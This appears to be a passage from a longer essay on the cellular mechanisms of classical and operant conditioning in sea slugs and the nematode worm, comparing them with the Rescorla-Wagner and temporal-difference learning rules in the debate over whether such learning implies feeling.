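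After 15 training trials, the slugs withdrew for longer in response to the paired stimulus than to the unpaired one, both 30 minutes and 24 hours later. The response to the unpaired stimulus also grew somewhat, which the experimenters attributed to sensitization. Suppose both stimuli produced a 10-second withdrawal before training, and afterwards the unpaired one produced 14 seconds and the paired one 22. Of the 12 seconds added to the paired response, sensitization would account for four and the pairing for eight. In follow-up experiments, a single trial produced a significant difference between the two responses, and more trials made it larger.

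The slugs learned best when the touch began half a second before the shock, and less well when it began one second before. They showed no learning when the gap was two, five or ten seconds, or when the shock came first. When touch and shock were simultaneous, there was a hint of learning, but it was not statistically significant. Many forms of conditioning in mammals and birds also work best with a gap of about half a second.

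### The extra step

The proposed mechanism, called activity-dependent facilitation, adds one step to sensitization. A touch makes its sensory neurons fire, and each spike lets in calcium. For a short time afterwards, the calcium makes adenylyl cyclase more responsive, so when the shock releases serotonin, those neurons make more cAMP than their inactive neighbours, which makes all the later steps larger too. Serotonin reaches the neurons for both touches, but the response to the paired touch strengthens most because its neurons have just fired.

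Hawkins and his colleagues tested the idea on a slug's nervous system removed from the body but still attached by its nerves to the tail. They used an electrode, rather than a touch to the skin, to make one sensory neuron fire just before each tail shock. A second sensory neuron fired at another time or not at all. They then measured the voltage change that a spike in each sensory neuron caused in a motor neuron. In one example, this change roughly doubled for the paired neuron and shrank slightly for the other. Across 33 experiments, the paired neurons' connections strengthened significantly more than those of either the 23 control neurons that had fired at another time or the 10 that had not fired.

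Further experiments compared this effect with sensitization. In 21 experiments, spikes lengthened more in paired neurons than in unpaired ones, and the potassium current that shrinks during sensitization also shrank more in the paired neurons. A puff of serotonin could replace the tail shock. Pairing spikes with serotonin had less effect in low-calcium seawater, as the hypothesis predicts, and raised cAMP production more than serotonin alone did.

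The neurons with the best-studied synapses may not carry the signal from a light touch. Walters argues that they respond mainly to hard pokes and pinches, and that the weak touches in many sensitization studies probably do not activate them. Researchers have since found a second set of siphon neurons with lower thresholds. If the training touch doesn't make the well-studied neurons fire, no calcium enters them, and the extra step must happen somewhere else. Making these neurons fire with an electrode shows what they can do, but doesn't show that a touch makes them fire. Colebrook and Lukowiak also found a mismatch in 1988 between gill movements and the activity of gill motor neurons, which did not reliably change together when both were recorded during training.

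### Changes in the receiving neuron

Everything described so far happens in the sensory neuron, on the sending, or presynaptic, side of the synapse. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron helps make the receiving neuron fire. The shock makes the motor neuron fire just after the touch, so Hebb's rule could also have explained the result. Hawkins and his colleagues tested this by holding the motor neuron at a voltage that prevented it from firing. The paired synapse strengthened anyway. Making the motor neuron fire with an electrode, without a shock, did not strengthen the synapse. They concluded that Hebb's rule was not involved.

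Later evidence has weakened that conclusion. The motor neuron has receptors of the NMDA type, which let in calcium only if transmitter arrives while the neuron is already partly excited, so they detect the kind of coincidence that Hebb had in mind. In 1996 and 1997 Geoffrey Murphy and David Glanzman reported that pairing lost its special effect when they blocked these receptors or filled the motor neuron with a substance that binds calcium. The earlier test may have failed to control the voltage at synapses far from the electrode. In his 2012 review, *The molecular biology of memory*, Kandel accepts that both sides of the synapse contribute.

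The shape of the learned response also suggests a change on the receiving side of the synapse. A slug's siphon flares after a shock to the tail and narrows after a shock to the head, which helps direct its defensive ink toward the attacker. When experimenters paired a touch near the front with a shock at the back, the siphon came to respond to the touch as it would to a shock at the back. If the touch neurons had only released more transmitter at all their synapses, the slug would have made its old response more strongly. A change that depends on which motor neurons the shock activates could explain the new shape.

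### Does the slug learn that the touch predicts the shock?

Learning theorists distinguish a cue that predicts an outcome from one that merely occurs with it. Hawkins and his colleagues gave two groups of slugs the same number of touch-shock pairings, but gave one group extra shocks between the pairings, without a touch before them. The touch predicted shock less reliably for that group, and those slugs learned less. This was surprising because the cascade suggests that extra shocks should only add sensitization.

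Hawkins and Kandel proposed a simple explanation in 1984. The pathway that carries the shock signal may itself habituate, so that extra shocks weaken it and each paired shock has less effect. The slug would then behave as if it kept track of how well the touch predicted the shock, without actually computing this. A computer simulation of the idea came close to the slugs' behaviour, though Hawkins doubted that habituation was the whole explanation.

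Slugs can also learn to associate a place with shock. In *Context-US learning in Aplysia californica*, Colwill, Absher and Roberts (1988) gave slugs a series of shocks in one setting and none in another. The slugs later showed a stronger defensive response in the setting where they had been shocked. Krasne and Glanzman report that slugs also learn less about a new cue if they are trained where they have already been shocked. This resembles blocking, in which an animal learns little about a cue because something else present already predicts the outcome. Blocking and similar effects appear in some invertebrates but not others (conditioned bees do not seem to show blocking), so Krasne and Glanzman think these effects come from particular circuits and are unlikely to follow from the basic cellular mechanism.

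Walters (1991), in *A Functional, Cellular, and Evolutionary Model of Nociceptive Plasticity in Aplysia*, suggests that activity-dependent facilitation is mainly useful for protecting wounds. A 45-second series of strong shocks to one spot on the tail strengthened responses to later touches at that spot for a week or more. The shock fires the neurons in the injured skin and releases serotonin at the same time, so the facilitation acts selectively on those neurons. The learning seen across the touch experiments would then be a side effect of this wound response, triggered by a touch elsewhere just before the shock. Each touch neuron covers such a small patch of skin that a predator would rarely touch the same patch twice, which makes the learning a poor warning system. I don't think this undermines the premise that slugs learn by reinforcement, though, since the shock still changes the response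 to the touch that came before it.

### The conditioned fear experiment

Smells make better warnings than touches, because a slug can detect them before an attacker reaches it. Edgar Walters, Thomas Carew and Eric Kandel used a smell as the warning in *Associative Learning in Aplysia* (1981), which presents evidence for "conditioned fear in an invertebrate". They exposed slugs to shrimp extract and then shocked them on the head. Control slugs received the extract and the shock at separate times. Pribadi and Chalasani report that five pairings were enough for the slugs to learn.

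The test was whether the extract changed the way the slugs responded to other things. In its presence, the trained slugs showed stronger versions of four defensive responses:

- withdrawal of the head
- withdrawal of the siphon
- release of ink
- escape locomotion, in which the slug crawls rapidly away

They also fed less. These behaviours differ enough to show that the smell had become linked to more than a single reflex. The withdrawals vary in strength, inking either happens or doesn't, escape is a long coordinated sequence, and feeding has nothing to do with defence.

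This pattern explains the use of the word "fear". Researchers infer conditioned fear in rats in much the same way, when a cue makes a rat startle more at a noise and stop pressing a lever for food. Walters, Carew and Kandel proposed that the shrimp extract had come to produce a central motivational state, a single internal condition that prepares the animal for danger by strengthening defence and suppressing feeding. Their argument is based on the cue's effects on behaviour, so "fear" here has a functional meaning.

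In 1983, Kandel's *From metapsychology to molecular biology* took the comparison further, likening sensitization in the slug to chronic anxiety in people and aversive conditioning to anticipatory anxiety, and tracing both kinds of learning to presynaptic facilitation. The behaviour is similar, since a sensitized slug responds more defensively to stimuli in general and a conditioned slug to a particular cue. But people with anxiety also report feeling anxious, and the slug experiments did not measure whether slugs feel anything.

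The other interpretation does not require a central state. Serotonin and other modulators reach many circuits at once. If training lets the smell trigger their release, several defensive responses will strengthen together because the same modulators affect them all. By 1991 Walters himself described the result as sensitization that had become conditioned to a warning signal. His definition of sensitization also includes the suppression of behaviour such as feeding, so it fits the reduced appetite.

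*Separate Effects of a Classical Conditioning Procedure on Respiratory Pumping*, a study of the related species *Aplysia fasciata*, makes a general fear state harder to assume. It describes pairing head shock with seawater that was too dilute, too salty or too acidic. An hour later, the pairing had increased only one response to the altered water, respiratory pumping. Shock sensitized swimming whether or not it had been paired with the water, and inking did not change. If every cue for shock produced one central state, pairing should have increased swimming and inking too. Perhaps bad water has a special connection with pumping that shrimp extract lacks, or the two species differ. In either case, pairing a cue with shock doesn't always change the slug's defences as a group.

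The two readings may describe the same thing at different levels. A motivational state has to act on the body somehow, and releasing modulators across many circuits is an obvious way to do so. The readings differ only if the state does something that the shared signal cannot, such as guiding a slug to an action it had never used to escape shock. The 1981 experiment did not test this. On both readings, the extract acquired negative functional valence, but neither settles whether the slug felt afraid.

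### Light and rotation in another sea slug

*Hermissenda crassicornis*, another marine slug, normally moves toward light, but clings to the surface beneath it when the water is rough. Experimenters imitate rough water by rotating the animal, which stimulates its balance organs. Krasne and Glanzman describe training in which light was paired with rotation 50 times a day for three days. The slugs then moved toward light less readily for up to 18 days. Presenting light and rotation at different times did not have this effect. In trained animals, light also makes the foot shorten, as rotation does.

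In *Hermissenda*, as in *Aplysia*, the memory involves a lasting drop in a potassium current. In *Hermissenda* the drop occurs in the light-sensing cells of the eye and makes them more excitable, while in *Aplysia* it occurs at the endings of touch neurons and makes them release more transmitter. Hawkins speculated that a modulator such as serotonin might start the process in both animals. Rotation works as a reinforcer in *Hermissenda* simply because it already makes the animal cling, and nothing in the procedure corresponds to a meal or an electric shock.

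### How a broad signal produces a specific memory

The *Aplysia* cascade explains how serotonin can strengthen the response to one touch more than another, even though serotonin carries no information about what came before the shock. The recent activity of each sensory neuron determines how much its synapses strengthen, so, as Hawkins points out, a single facilitatory neuron connected to all the sensory neurons would in principle be enough. The brief effect of calcium would also explain why the touch has to come shortly before the shock, and the growth of new synaptic sites helps explain why a memory can outlast the training by weeks.

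This makes serotonin in the slug look more like a general reinforcement signal than anything yet found in the worm. But feeling is not part of the explanation at any step from the shock to the muscle.

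## How does a sea slug learn from reward?

*Aplysia* also learns from food, which can change both how often the slug performs an action and how it responds to a touch. For food, the reinforcement signal appears to be dopamine, whereas a shock works largely through serotonin. Much of the evidence comes from John Byrne's laboratory at the University of Texas in Houston, which trained freely moving slugs, then nerve centres removed from the body, and finally single neurons in a dish.

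### Biting and the circuit behind it

A slug feeds with its radula, a tongue-like organ whose two halves can close around a piece of seaweed. In each cycle the radula pushes forward (protraction) and then pulls back (retraction). The radula draws food in if its halves close mainly during retraction, and pushes unwanted material out if they close mainly during protraction.

Slugs mix these two movements unpredictably, even without food. Nargeot and Simmers (2012), in *Functional Organization and Adaptability of a Decision-Making Network in Aplysia*, interpret this as a trial-and-error search for food. The variability seems to come mainly from the buccal ganglia, two clusters of neurons on the muscles of the mouth. Even when removed from the slug, they keep producing the neural activity for both movements at irregular intervals, and researchers can tell from nerve recordings which movement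 the radula would have made.

Nargeot and Simmers count 16 pairs of identified neurons in this circuit. A few are essential. Silencing B63 or B31/32 prevents protraction from starting, and retraction does not occur without B64. B51 is not essential. It stays silent during rejection patterns but fires intensely during ingestion patterns, when it helps close the radula during retraction. Exciting B51 with a small current made ingestion patterns more common, and silencing it made them rarer.

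B51's burst is all-or-nothing. If its voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron enters a plateau potential, a state of sustained firing that lasts several seconds. A small change in the threshold can therefore affect whether the slug takes something in or pushes it out.

### A touch that comes before food

Classical conditioning works with food much as it does with shock. Lechner, Douglas Baxter and Byrne used a touch to the lips as the CS and food as the US in *Behavioral and cellular analysis of classical conditioning of feeding behavior in Aplysia* (2000). After training, the touch made slugs bite more, and the memory lasted at least 24 hours.

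Lechner then removed the feeding circuit from trained and control slugs and stimulated AT4, a nerve that may carry the signal from the lips. Circuits from trained slugs produced more feeding patterns, mostly of the ingestion type, and B31/32, a neuron that starts these patterns, received stronger excitatory input. These changes appeared only when AT4 was stimulated. The slugs therefore seem to have learned about the touch, since a general increase in readiness to feed should have strengthened the effect of other inputs too.

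The food signal reaches the circuit through a branch of the oesophageal nerve, which runs from the buccal ganglia toward the gut. Slugs need this branch for the lip-touch learning, and in experiments on isolated ganglia, electrically stimulating it can replace food as the reward.

### Rewarding a bite without food

In 2002, Byrne's laboratory used the same nerve for operant conditioning. The team first hooked a fine wire around it and recorded from slugs that were free to move. The nerve was nearly silent when a slug bit at nothing, but fired in bouts of about three seconds, at roughly 30 impulses a second, when the slug swallowed seaweed.

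The team then imitated those bouts with electric pulses. They put each slug in a bowl of seawater with some seaweed extract, which makes spontaneous bites more frequent, and counted bites for five minutes. Ten minutes of training followed. One group received a three-second burst of stimulation each time the jaws closed after a bite, much as rats in other experiments press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain. A second, "yoked" group received the same sequence of bursts, but the timing had nothing to do with their own bites. A third group received none. The average numbers of bites per five minutes, across 49 slugs, were:

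| Group | Before training | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated after each bite | 10.5 | 11.4 | 15.1 |
| Yoked | 15.1 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| Unstimulated | 13.1 | 13.0 | 9.6 |

The experimenters tested some slugs immediately after training and others 24 hours after it began, with no stimulation during the test. Both times, the slugs that had received bursts after their own bites bit significantly more than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

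The most important comparison is with the yoked slugs, which received just as much stimulation, so a general arousing effect like sensitization cannot explain the difference. Some of their bursts of stimulation must have followed a bite by chance, but that would probably have made the groups more alike. The rewarded slugs started with the lowest average, and low scores tend to rise on a second count even without training. That might explain part of their increase during training, but it probably doesn't explain why they ended up above both other groups.

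The stimulation usually caused no visible movement, so it was not simply triggering bites. A slug can smell, touch and taste real food before swallowing it, so in an ordinary feeding experiment it might be learning that those sensations predict a meal. In this experiment, only the bite reliably came before the reward. This is good evidence for premise 1, that *Aplysia* learns by reinforcement, and it extends the premise from reflexes to an action the slug produces spontaneously.

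The experiment provides little evidence about premise 2. The slug ate nothing during training, but the burst imitated a signal that normally accompanies swallowing, so if swallowing feels good to a slug, the burst might have too.

### What changed in B51

The team trained another set of slugs, with bursts either after bites or at yoked times, and then removed their buccal ganglia to record from B51. The person recording did not know which training each slug had received. The measurements came an average of 100 minutes after training.

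In the rewarded slugs, B51 had a lower burst threshold and a higher input resistance than in the yoked slugs. The burst threshold is the smallest current that sets off a plateau potential. In one matched pair, it was 6 nanoamperes in the rewarded slug and 14 in the yoked slug. Input resistance determines how far a given current shifts the cell's voltage. If it rose from 3 to 4 megohms, for example, then by Ohm's law a current of 5 nanoamperes would shift the voltage by 20 millivolts instead of 15, bringing the cell closer to a plateau potential. The resting voltage was the same in both groups.

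Both changes make B51 more likely to fire, which makes an ingestion pattern more likely. But the recordings alone could not show that B51 stored the memory. Some other neuron might have been sending it a steady signal that kept it excitable. The changes might also have resulted from the extra biting, since B51 fires during ingestion.

### One neuron in a dish

To separate these possibilities, the researchers removed B51 neurons from untrained slugs and grew them in dishes for four or five days, so nothing else in the slug could influence them. The team used a plateau potential in place of the bite and a puff of dopamine in place of the reward.

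Earlier findings led to the choice of dopamine, as Lorenzetti, Baxter and Byrne describe in *Molecular mechanisms underlying a cellular analogue of operant reward learning*. Isolated buccal ganglia produce more ingestion patterns if a shock to the oesophageal nerve follows each one, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevents this increase. The nerve is also rich in dopamine-containing fibres. Shocking the nerve after B51's plateau potentials was enough to increase ingestion patterns later, even without a complete feeding pattern.

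In the dish, the experimenters injected current into each neuron to trigger seven plateau potentials over ten minutes. Half of the neurons received six seconds of dopamine immediately after each plateau, and the other half received it 40 seconds later. Only the neurons with immediate dopamine showed the changes found in trained slugs. In one of them, the burst threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.5 nanoamperes, while in a neuron with delayed dopamine it stayed at 0.7. Both groups had fired equally often and received the same amount of dopamine, so neither activity nor dopamine alone explains the result.

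The experimenters call the immediate dopamine "contingent", but the word means less here than it does for a slug. In behavioural research, a reward is contingent on an action if it is more likely after the action than without it:

contingency = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

This difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for a slug that receives a burst after every bite and at no other time, and close to zero for a yoked slug. In the dish, however, dopamine followed every plateau in both groups, and only the delay differed. The experiment therefore shows that the plateau and the dopamine must come close together in time. A fuller test of contingency would add puffs of dopamine between the pairings, as Hawkins and his colleagues did with shocks.

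Also, a slug bites without prompting, whereas the experimenter made B51 fire with a pulse of current. The procedure could reasonably be described as pairing two stimuli, the current and a puff of dopamine. The case for calling it operant is that the change makes the cell's own activity easier to produce, and that the same change occurs in slugs rewarded for biting.

Brembs, Baxter and Byrne found in *Extending In Vitro Conditioning in Aplysia to Analyze Operant and Classical Processes* that isolated ganglia still learned when the reinforcement was delayed, shortened or signalled in advance, so the 40-second result does not establish a limit for the whole circuit either.

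### How the cell registers the pairing

Lorenzetti and his colleagues used the cultured neurons to work out how B51 responds to activity and dopamine together. They propose this sequence:

1. During a plateau potential, calcium enters B51 and activates protein kinase C, an enzyme of the same type as protein kinase A.
2. Dopamine binds to a receptor resembling the D1 receptor of mammals, which switches on adenylyl cyclase, the enzyme that makes cAMP.
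3. Protein kinase C probably makes adenylyl cyclase more responsive, so dopamine that arrives soon after a plateau produces extra cAMP.
4. After repeated pairings, there is enough cAMP for protein kinase A to raise the cell's input resistance and lower its burst threshold.

Blocking either kinase prevented the learning. Injecting cAMP into the cell produced both changes without training, even when protein kinase C was blocked. A drug that activates protein kinase C also produced them, but only if the cAMP pathway was working. Protein kinase C therefore acts before cAMP. Neither a weak dose of the drug nor seven puffs of dopamine had any effect alone, but together they worked as well as training.

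The meeting point at adenylyl cyclase is inferred, partly from experiments on other kinds of cells. In those cells, a drug that activates protein kinase C raised cAMP production about threefold, and one that activates adenylyl cyclase raised it about sixfold. Together the drugs raised it about twelvefold, more than the eightfold expected if the two increases simply added. B51 makes a related form of adenylyl cyclase.

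This closely resembles the extra step in the slug's touch neurons, but with dopamine instead of serotonin, and calcium here seems to act through protein kinase C. Dopamine's role in B51 looks different from its role in the worm. Supplying dopamine in the worm's surroundings restored some kinds of learning, but in B51, dopamine that arrives 40 seconds late has no measurable effect on either property.

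### More frequent and more regular biting

B51 helps determine which movement the radula makes, but it does not start the feeding cycle, so it cannot explain why a rewarded slug also bites more often. The neurons that start the cycle include B63, which can set off a complete pattern, and B30 and B65, which can do so by exciting B63. In an untrained slug, these cells burst irregularly, and any of them may fire first.

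Nargeot and Simmers describe experiments in which slugs received food whenever they made a spontaneous ingestion movement. After several minutes, the movements became much more frequent, and for several hours they came in a regular rhythm that the researchers call "compulsive-like". Food given regardless of the slug's movements did not have this effect, nor did a neutral food stimulus after each movement.

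The three kinds of starter neuron had changed too. Each now fired in rhythmic bursts when the experimenters isolated its activity from the rest of the circuit. The electrical connections between B63 and the other two, which carry current directly from cell to cell, had become stronger. As a result, B63 consistently fired first and the others followed shortly after.

To test whether the stronger connections caused the rhythm, the researchers used dynamic clamp, which injects current to imitate a stronger or weaker connection. Strengthening the connections in untrained ganglia made the patterns regular, and weakening them in trained ganglia made the patterns irregular again. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the starter neurons contribute to the rhythm, while B51 biases the patterns towards ingestion rather than rejection. "Compulsive-like" describes only how the movements repeat,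 and these experiments do not show that the slug craves anything.

Costa, Baxter and Byrne (2022), in *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning*, looked for changes across the wider circuit. They stained isolated buccal ganglia with a dye that reveals changes in voltage and recorded about 100 neurons in each preparation, about a third of which were active. Seven preparations received nerve stimulation after each ingestion pattern, and seven yoked controls received the same stimulation at times unrelated to their ingestion patterns. The rate of ingestion patterns rose by a median of 0.27 a minute in the first group and 0.10 in the second. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they produced other patterns.

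Reward did not measurably raise the neurons' overall firing rate. A statistical method reduced most of their activity to two groups of cells, one active during protraction and the other during retraction. After reward training, the retraction group peaked slightly earlier in the cycle, while the timing of the protraction group did not change significantly. The shift and the sample were both small, but the selective effect makes sense because the stimulation came just after retraction ended, when the retraction neurons had been active most recently.

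Costa and colleagues connect this with the credit assignment problem, which is how to determine which parts of a learning system should change after a reward. If recent activity leaves a brief chemical trace in a neuron, as it seems to in B51, the circuit can solve part of this problem without any cell recording which action earned the reward. It is still unclear which neurons caused the earlier peak. B51 was probably outside the retraction group in these recordings because of its position in the ganglion.

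### The same neuron changes in opposite ways

A sea slug learns to bite more when food follows either a touch to its lips (classical conditioning) or a spontaneous bite (operant conditioning). In *Cellular mechanisms of operant and classical conditioning*, Lorenzetti notes a long debate over whether the two kinds of learning differ in mechanism at all. Baxter and Byrne (2006) point out in *Feeding behavior of Aplysia* that both use the same nerve and the same transmitter, dopamine, and both change the neuron B51, so the slug's feeding circuit allows a direct comparison.

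Operant and classical conditioning change the excitability of neuron B51 in opposite directions. After operant conditioning, B51 has a lower burst threshold and a higher input resistance. After classical conditioning, its threshold is higher and its resistance is unchanged. The classical result seems odd at first, because a less excitable B51 should make ingestion less likely.

B51's inputs probably explain this. Nargeot and Simmers report that classical conditioning makes the touch pathway better at triggering both B31/32 and bursts in B51. A strong enough signal from the lips can overcome B51's higher threshold, while weaker signals from elsewhere become less likely to do so. That would help make the bite specific to the touch. Operant conditioning doesn't link the bite to a particular touch, so making B51 easier to activate in general increases ingestion whenever the circuit starts a cycle.

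It is less certain how dopamine produces opposite changes in the same cell, B51. Lorenzetti and colleagues suggest that dopamine interacts with a transmitter released by the touch pathway in classical conditioning, and with protein kinase C activated by the cell's own activity in operant conditioning. They had not identified the molecule that would detect dopamine and the transmitter together. If they are right, dopamine's effect on B51 depends on what else has just happened to the cell, even though the slug bites more after both kinds of conditioning.

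### Which part of the procedure is the reward?

In the sea, a slug's obvious reward is seaweed. In the laboratory, researchers replaced the seaweed first with a burst of activity in a nerve, then with dopamine, and then with a drug that activates the D1-like dopamine receptor. Each replacement worked as a reward only if it came soon after the activity it was meant to reinforce.

Injected cAMP is different, because it produces the effect of training in B51 directly, without any preceding plateau. If a reward must depend on its relation to an earlier action, then dopamine acting on its receptor is the last step in the sequence that can count as a reward.

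Even so, calling the puff of dopamine a reward relies on what dopamine does in the whole slug. An isolated neuron has nothing to approach or avoid. Its plateau potential represents a bite only because B51 helps draw food in when it is part of the feeding circuit, and dopamine represents food only because the oesophageal nerve seems to release it during swallowing. Harry Klopf's theory that individual neurons seek reward would let us call the dopamine a reward more literally, but the dish experiment can be explained without it. The experiment shows that one component of reward learning can work alone, but this does not establish that a neuron has been rewarded.

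The isolated buccal ganglia are harder to dismiss. Without the mouth, the gut or the rest of the nervous system, they spontaneously produce feeding patterns, and they produce more of one pattern when nerve stimulation follows it. If this counts as reinforcement, any feeling that reinforcement requires would have to occur within the ganglia. Someone who finds that implausible could reply that only a whole animal can be reinforced, but would then need to explain what the missing parts add, since learning still occurs without them.

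## How do the worm and the slug compare with simple artificial learners?

Learning in *Aplysia* reduces to a few quantities: how active a cell has just been, how much serotonin or dopamine reaches it, and how much its connections or excitability change as a result. A program can store these quantities as numbers and update them with a line or two of arithmetic. If such a program reproduces the behaviour of a worm or a slug, that behaviour alone is not evidence that the animal has anything more complex inside it.

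### Learning from surprise

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for classical conditioning in 1972. It gives each cue a strength, V, which is how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α(λ − V_total)

Here λ is the size of the outcome received, V_total is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the received and expected outcomes.

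Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 and the outcome has size 1. Cue A starts with no strength, so the error on the first trial is 1 and A's strength rises to 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7, and A's strength rises by another 0.21. After n trials its strength is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or about 0.97 after ten.

Now present A together with a new cue, B, before the same outcome. A already predicts nearly all of it, so the error on the first joint trial is only 0.03, and each cue gains less than 0.01. Ten joint trials leave B near 0.01. Had A received no earlier training, the two cues would have divided the outcome equally and B would have reached 0.5. This is blocking, and its extent depends on how much A had been through beforehand:

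| Earlier trials with A alone | A before the joint trials | A after ten joint trials | B after ten joint trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Ten | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Leon Kamin had reported blocking in rats a few years earlier, and Rescorla and Wagner designed their rule to account for it. A cruder rule that strengthened any cue coming just before the outcome would give B the same strength regardless of A's history. The *Aplysia* cascade looks at first like that cruder rule, because a synapse strengthens when calcium and serotonin coincide, and no step subtracts the expected shock from the actual one. Blocking is therefore a useful test of how closely an animal's learning resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

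The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, divides time into small steps (*SSCC TD*, a simulation of blocking in rabbits, uses steps of a twentieth of a second). The error at each step is r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward just received, V(next) and V(now) are the predictions of future reward after and before the step, and γ discounts later rewards. If a reward of 1 follows a cue and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the error when the reward arrives is 1 at first, because the reward is unpredicted. After training, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 when the cue appears, so the error of 1 occurs then. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the experimenter withholds the reward, the error is −1. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his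 colleagues recorded much the same pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys, which fired at unexpected juice, later fired at the cue instead, and paused when the expected juice did not come. The experiments on dopamine in worms and in the slug's neuron B51 did not test for this shift.

### Blocking in the worm

*Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans* (Merritt, Melkis and colleagues, 2019) first reported blocking in the worm. Cue A was a salt, ammonium chloride, cue B was the smell of benzaldehyde, and the outcome was hunger. Untrained worms approach both cues. The blocking group spent an hour without food on salty agar, then a second hour in the same conditions with benzaldehyde on the lid of the dish. A comparison group spent an hour without food and with neither cue, then another hour without food and with benzaldehyde alone.

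After training, the comparison worms moved away from benzaldehyde. The worms that had started with salt had learned significantly less about benzaldehyde, although they avoided salt about as much as worms trained on salt alone. When the experimenters presented benzaldehyde first instead, the worms learned less about salt.

In rats, blocking often abolishes learning about the second cue, but in the worms it only reduced that learning. The equation also gives partial blocking when the first cue has had too little training, as the middle row of the table shows, so this difference alone doesn't count against it. An hour of hunger on salt may have been too short for full blocking.

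Merritt and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the blocked worms remembered what they had learned about benzaldehyde but failed to show it because the test changed their surroundings. In context conditioning, an animal recalls what it has learned better in the place where it learned it. The blocked worms had met benzaldehyde on salty agar but taken the test on plain agar, so the team repeated the test on salty agar. Worms that had met salt and benzaldehyde together, without the earlier hour on salt, seemed to have learned little when tested on plain agar but showed full learning on salty agar. Salty agar made no difference for worms that had spent the earlier hour on salt. The worm therefore shows both context conditioning and blocking, and the change of surroundings doesn't explain the blocking.

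Two further results are harder to reconcile with the equation. The first comes from mutants in *hen-1*, a gene for a secreted protein that worms need to combine information from different senses. These mutants taste salt normally, but after being starved on it for an hour, they approached it as readily as untrained worms did. With A's strength still at zero, the equation predicts no blocking. But the mutants showed about as much blocking as normal worms, and testing them on salty agar did not restore the missing learning.

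Merritt and colleagues suggest that the mutants may store the salt memory without being able to act on it. If so, A's strength is high even though the worms' behavior doesn't show it, and the result is consistent with the equation. In a second *hen-1* strain, the difference between trained and untrained worms came closer to significance, so that strain may have kept some salt learning. Alternatively, an hour of tasting salt might interfere with later learning about benzaldehyde, whether or not the worm is hungry during that hour. A group that spent the first hour on salty agar with food would have tested this, but the comparisons did not include one.

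The second result concerns EGL-4, the enzyme that builds up in the nucleus of the AWC neuron when a worm learns to ignore butanone. It also builds up there when a worm learns about benzaldehyde, and earlier work had found this step necessary and sufficient for that learning. After blocking, EGL-4 still entered the nucleus about as much as in worms exposed to benzaldehyde alone. It should have stayed out if blocking had stopped the worm from storing anything about benzaldehyde. Merritt and colleagues conclude that the worm probably stores the benzaldehyde memory and that the salt memory interferes with its retrieval.

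That conclusion relies on eight blocked worms and nine comparison worms. Since behavioural blocking was only partial, the matching drop in EGL-4 might also be partial, and a sample this small could easily miss it. If the conclusion is right, the worm behaves roughly as the equation predicts but for a different reason. The equation keeps B weak because almost no error is left to learn from, whereas in the worm the molecular change for B takes place and something later in the circuit keeps it from affecting behaviour.

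### Slugs, crickets and severed spinal cords

Merritt and colleagues also list *Aplysia* and *Hermissenda* among the animals that appear to show blocking. For *Aplysia*, the evidence is Krasne and Glanzman's report that slugs learn less about a new cue in a place where they have already been shocked. The equation can account for this simply by treating the place as another cue with its own strength. But this makes blocking hard to distinguish from the effect of context in *Aplysia*, unlike in the worm.

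Evidence for blocking in other animals is mixed. Fruit flies do not seem to show it, and results from honeybees conflict. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate blocking even in rodents, where it was first studied.

Crickets give the clearest contrast with the worm. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* (Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez, 2018) describes experiments in which thirsty crickets learned that one cue predicted water and then received that cue together with a second one. The crickets did not respond to the second cue, even after a single joint trial. Some rivals to prediction error theory attribute this effect, called blocking, to a loss of attention to the uninformative cue. But attention can fall only after the animal has found the cue uninformative, so on those theories the first joint trial should have produced learning.

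A further experiment tested the retrieval explanation. The researchers gave crickets a drug that blocks octopamine, which carries the signal for water, and then paired a cue with water. The crickets formed no measurable response. After the drug wore off, they still did not learn from the same pairing, whereas crickets that had received the cue and the water separately under the drug learned normally. Mizunami and colleagues had predicted this result. In their proposed circuit, the drug prevents the cue from controlling behaviour but does not block a second process, through which the cue comes to cancel the water signal. By the time the drug wears off, the water is already expected, so no prediction error remains.

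So an insect may well compute something like Rescorla and Wagner's subtraction, while the worm gets a similar result by interference. Such results don't seem to require a brain. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a review of learning across the animal kingdom, reports that features of this family of effects, which includes blocking and second-order conditioning, appear even in rats after surgery has separated the spinal cord from the brain.

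### Blocking from the slug's own parts

In second-order conditioning, an animal that has learned to expect a shock after touch A learns to respond to touch B when B precedes A, with no further shocks. In 1984 Robert Hawkins and Eric Kandel proposed that both this and blocking could arise from the cell mechanisms already known in *Aplysia*, provided that the touch neurons also connect to the facilitatory neurons, which release serotonin after a shock. Dean Buonomano, Douglas Baxter and John Byrne simulated a small network along these lines in 1990. Raymond, Byrne and Buonomano, in the encyclopedia article *Conditioning, Cellular and Network Schemes for Higher-Order Features of Classical*, explain how it works:

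1. Touch A comes just before a shock. Activity-dependent facilitation strengthens the connections from A's neuron to the motor neuron and also to the facilitatory neuron.
2. Touch A can now fire the facilitatory neuron by itself.
3. If B then comes just before A, the serotonin that A triggers strengthens B's connections as a shock would have done. This is second-order conditioning.
4. If A and B come together before a shock, A fires the facilitatory neuron immediately. The serotonin arrives with no gap after touch B, and the mechanism needs a gap. When the shock follows, the facilitatory neuron is too depleted to release much more. B stays weak, which is blocking.

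In the network, A does not weaken, even though the shock has become ineffective for both touches. This result depends on the assumption that an already strengthened touch neuron can go on strengthening without a gap.

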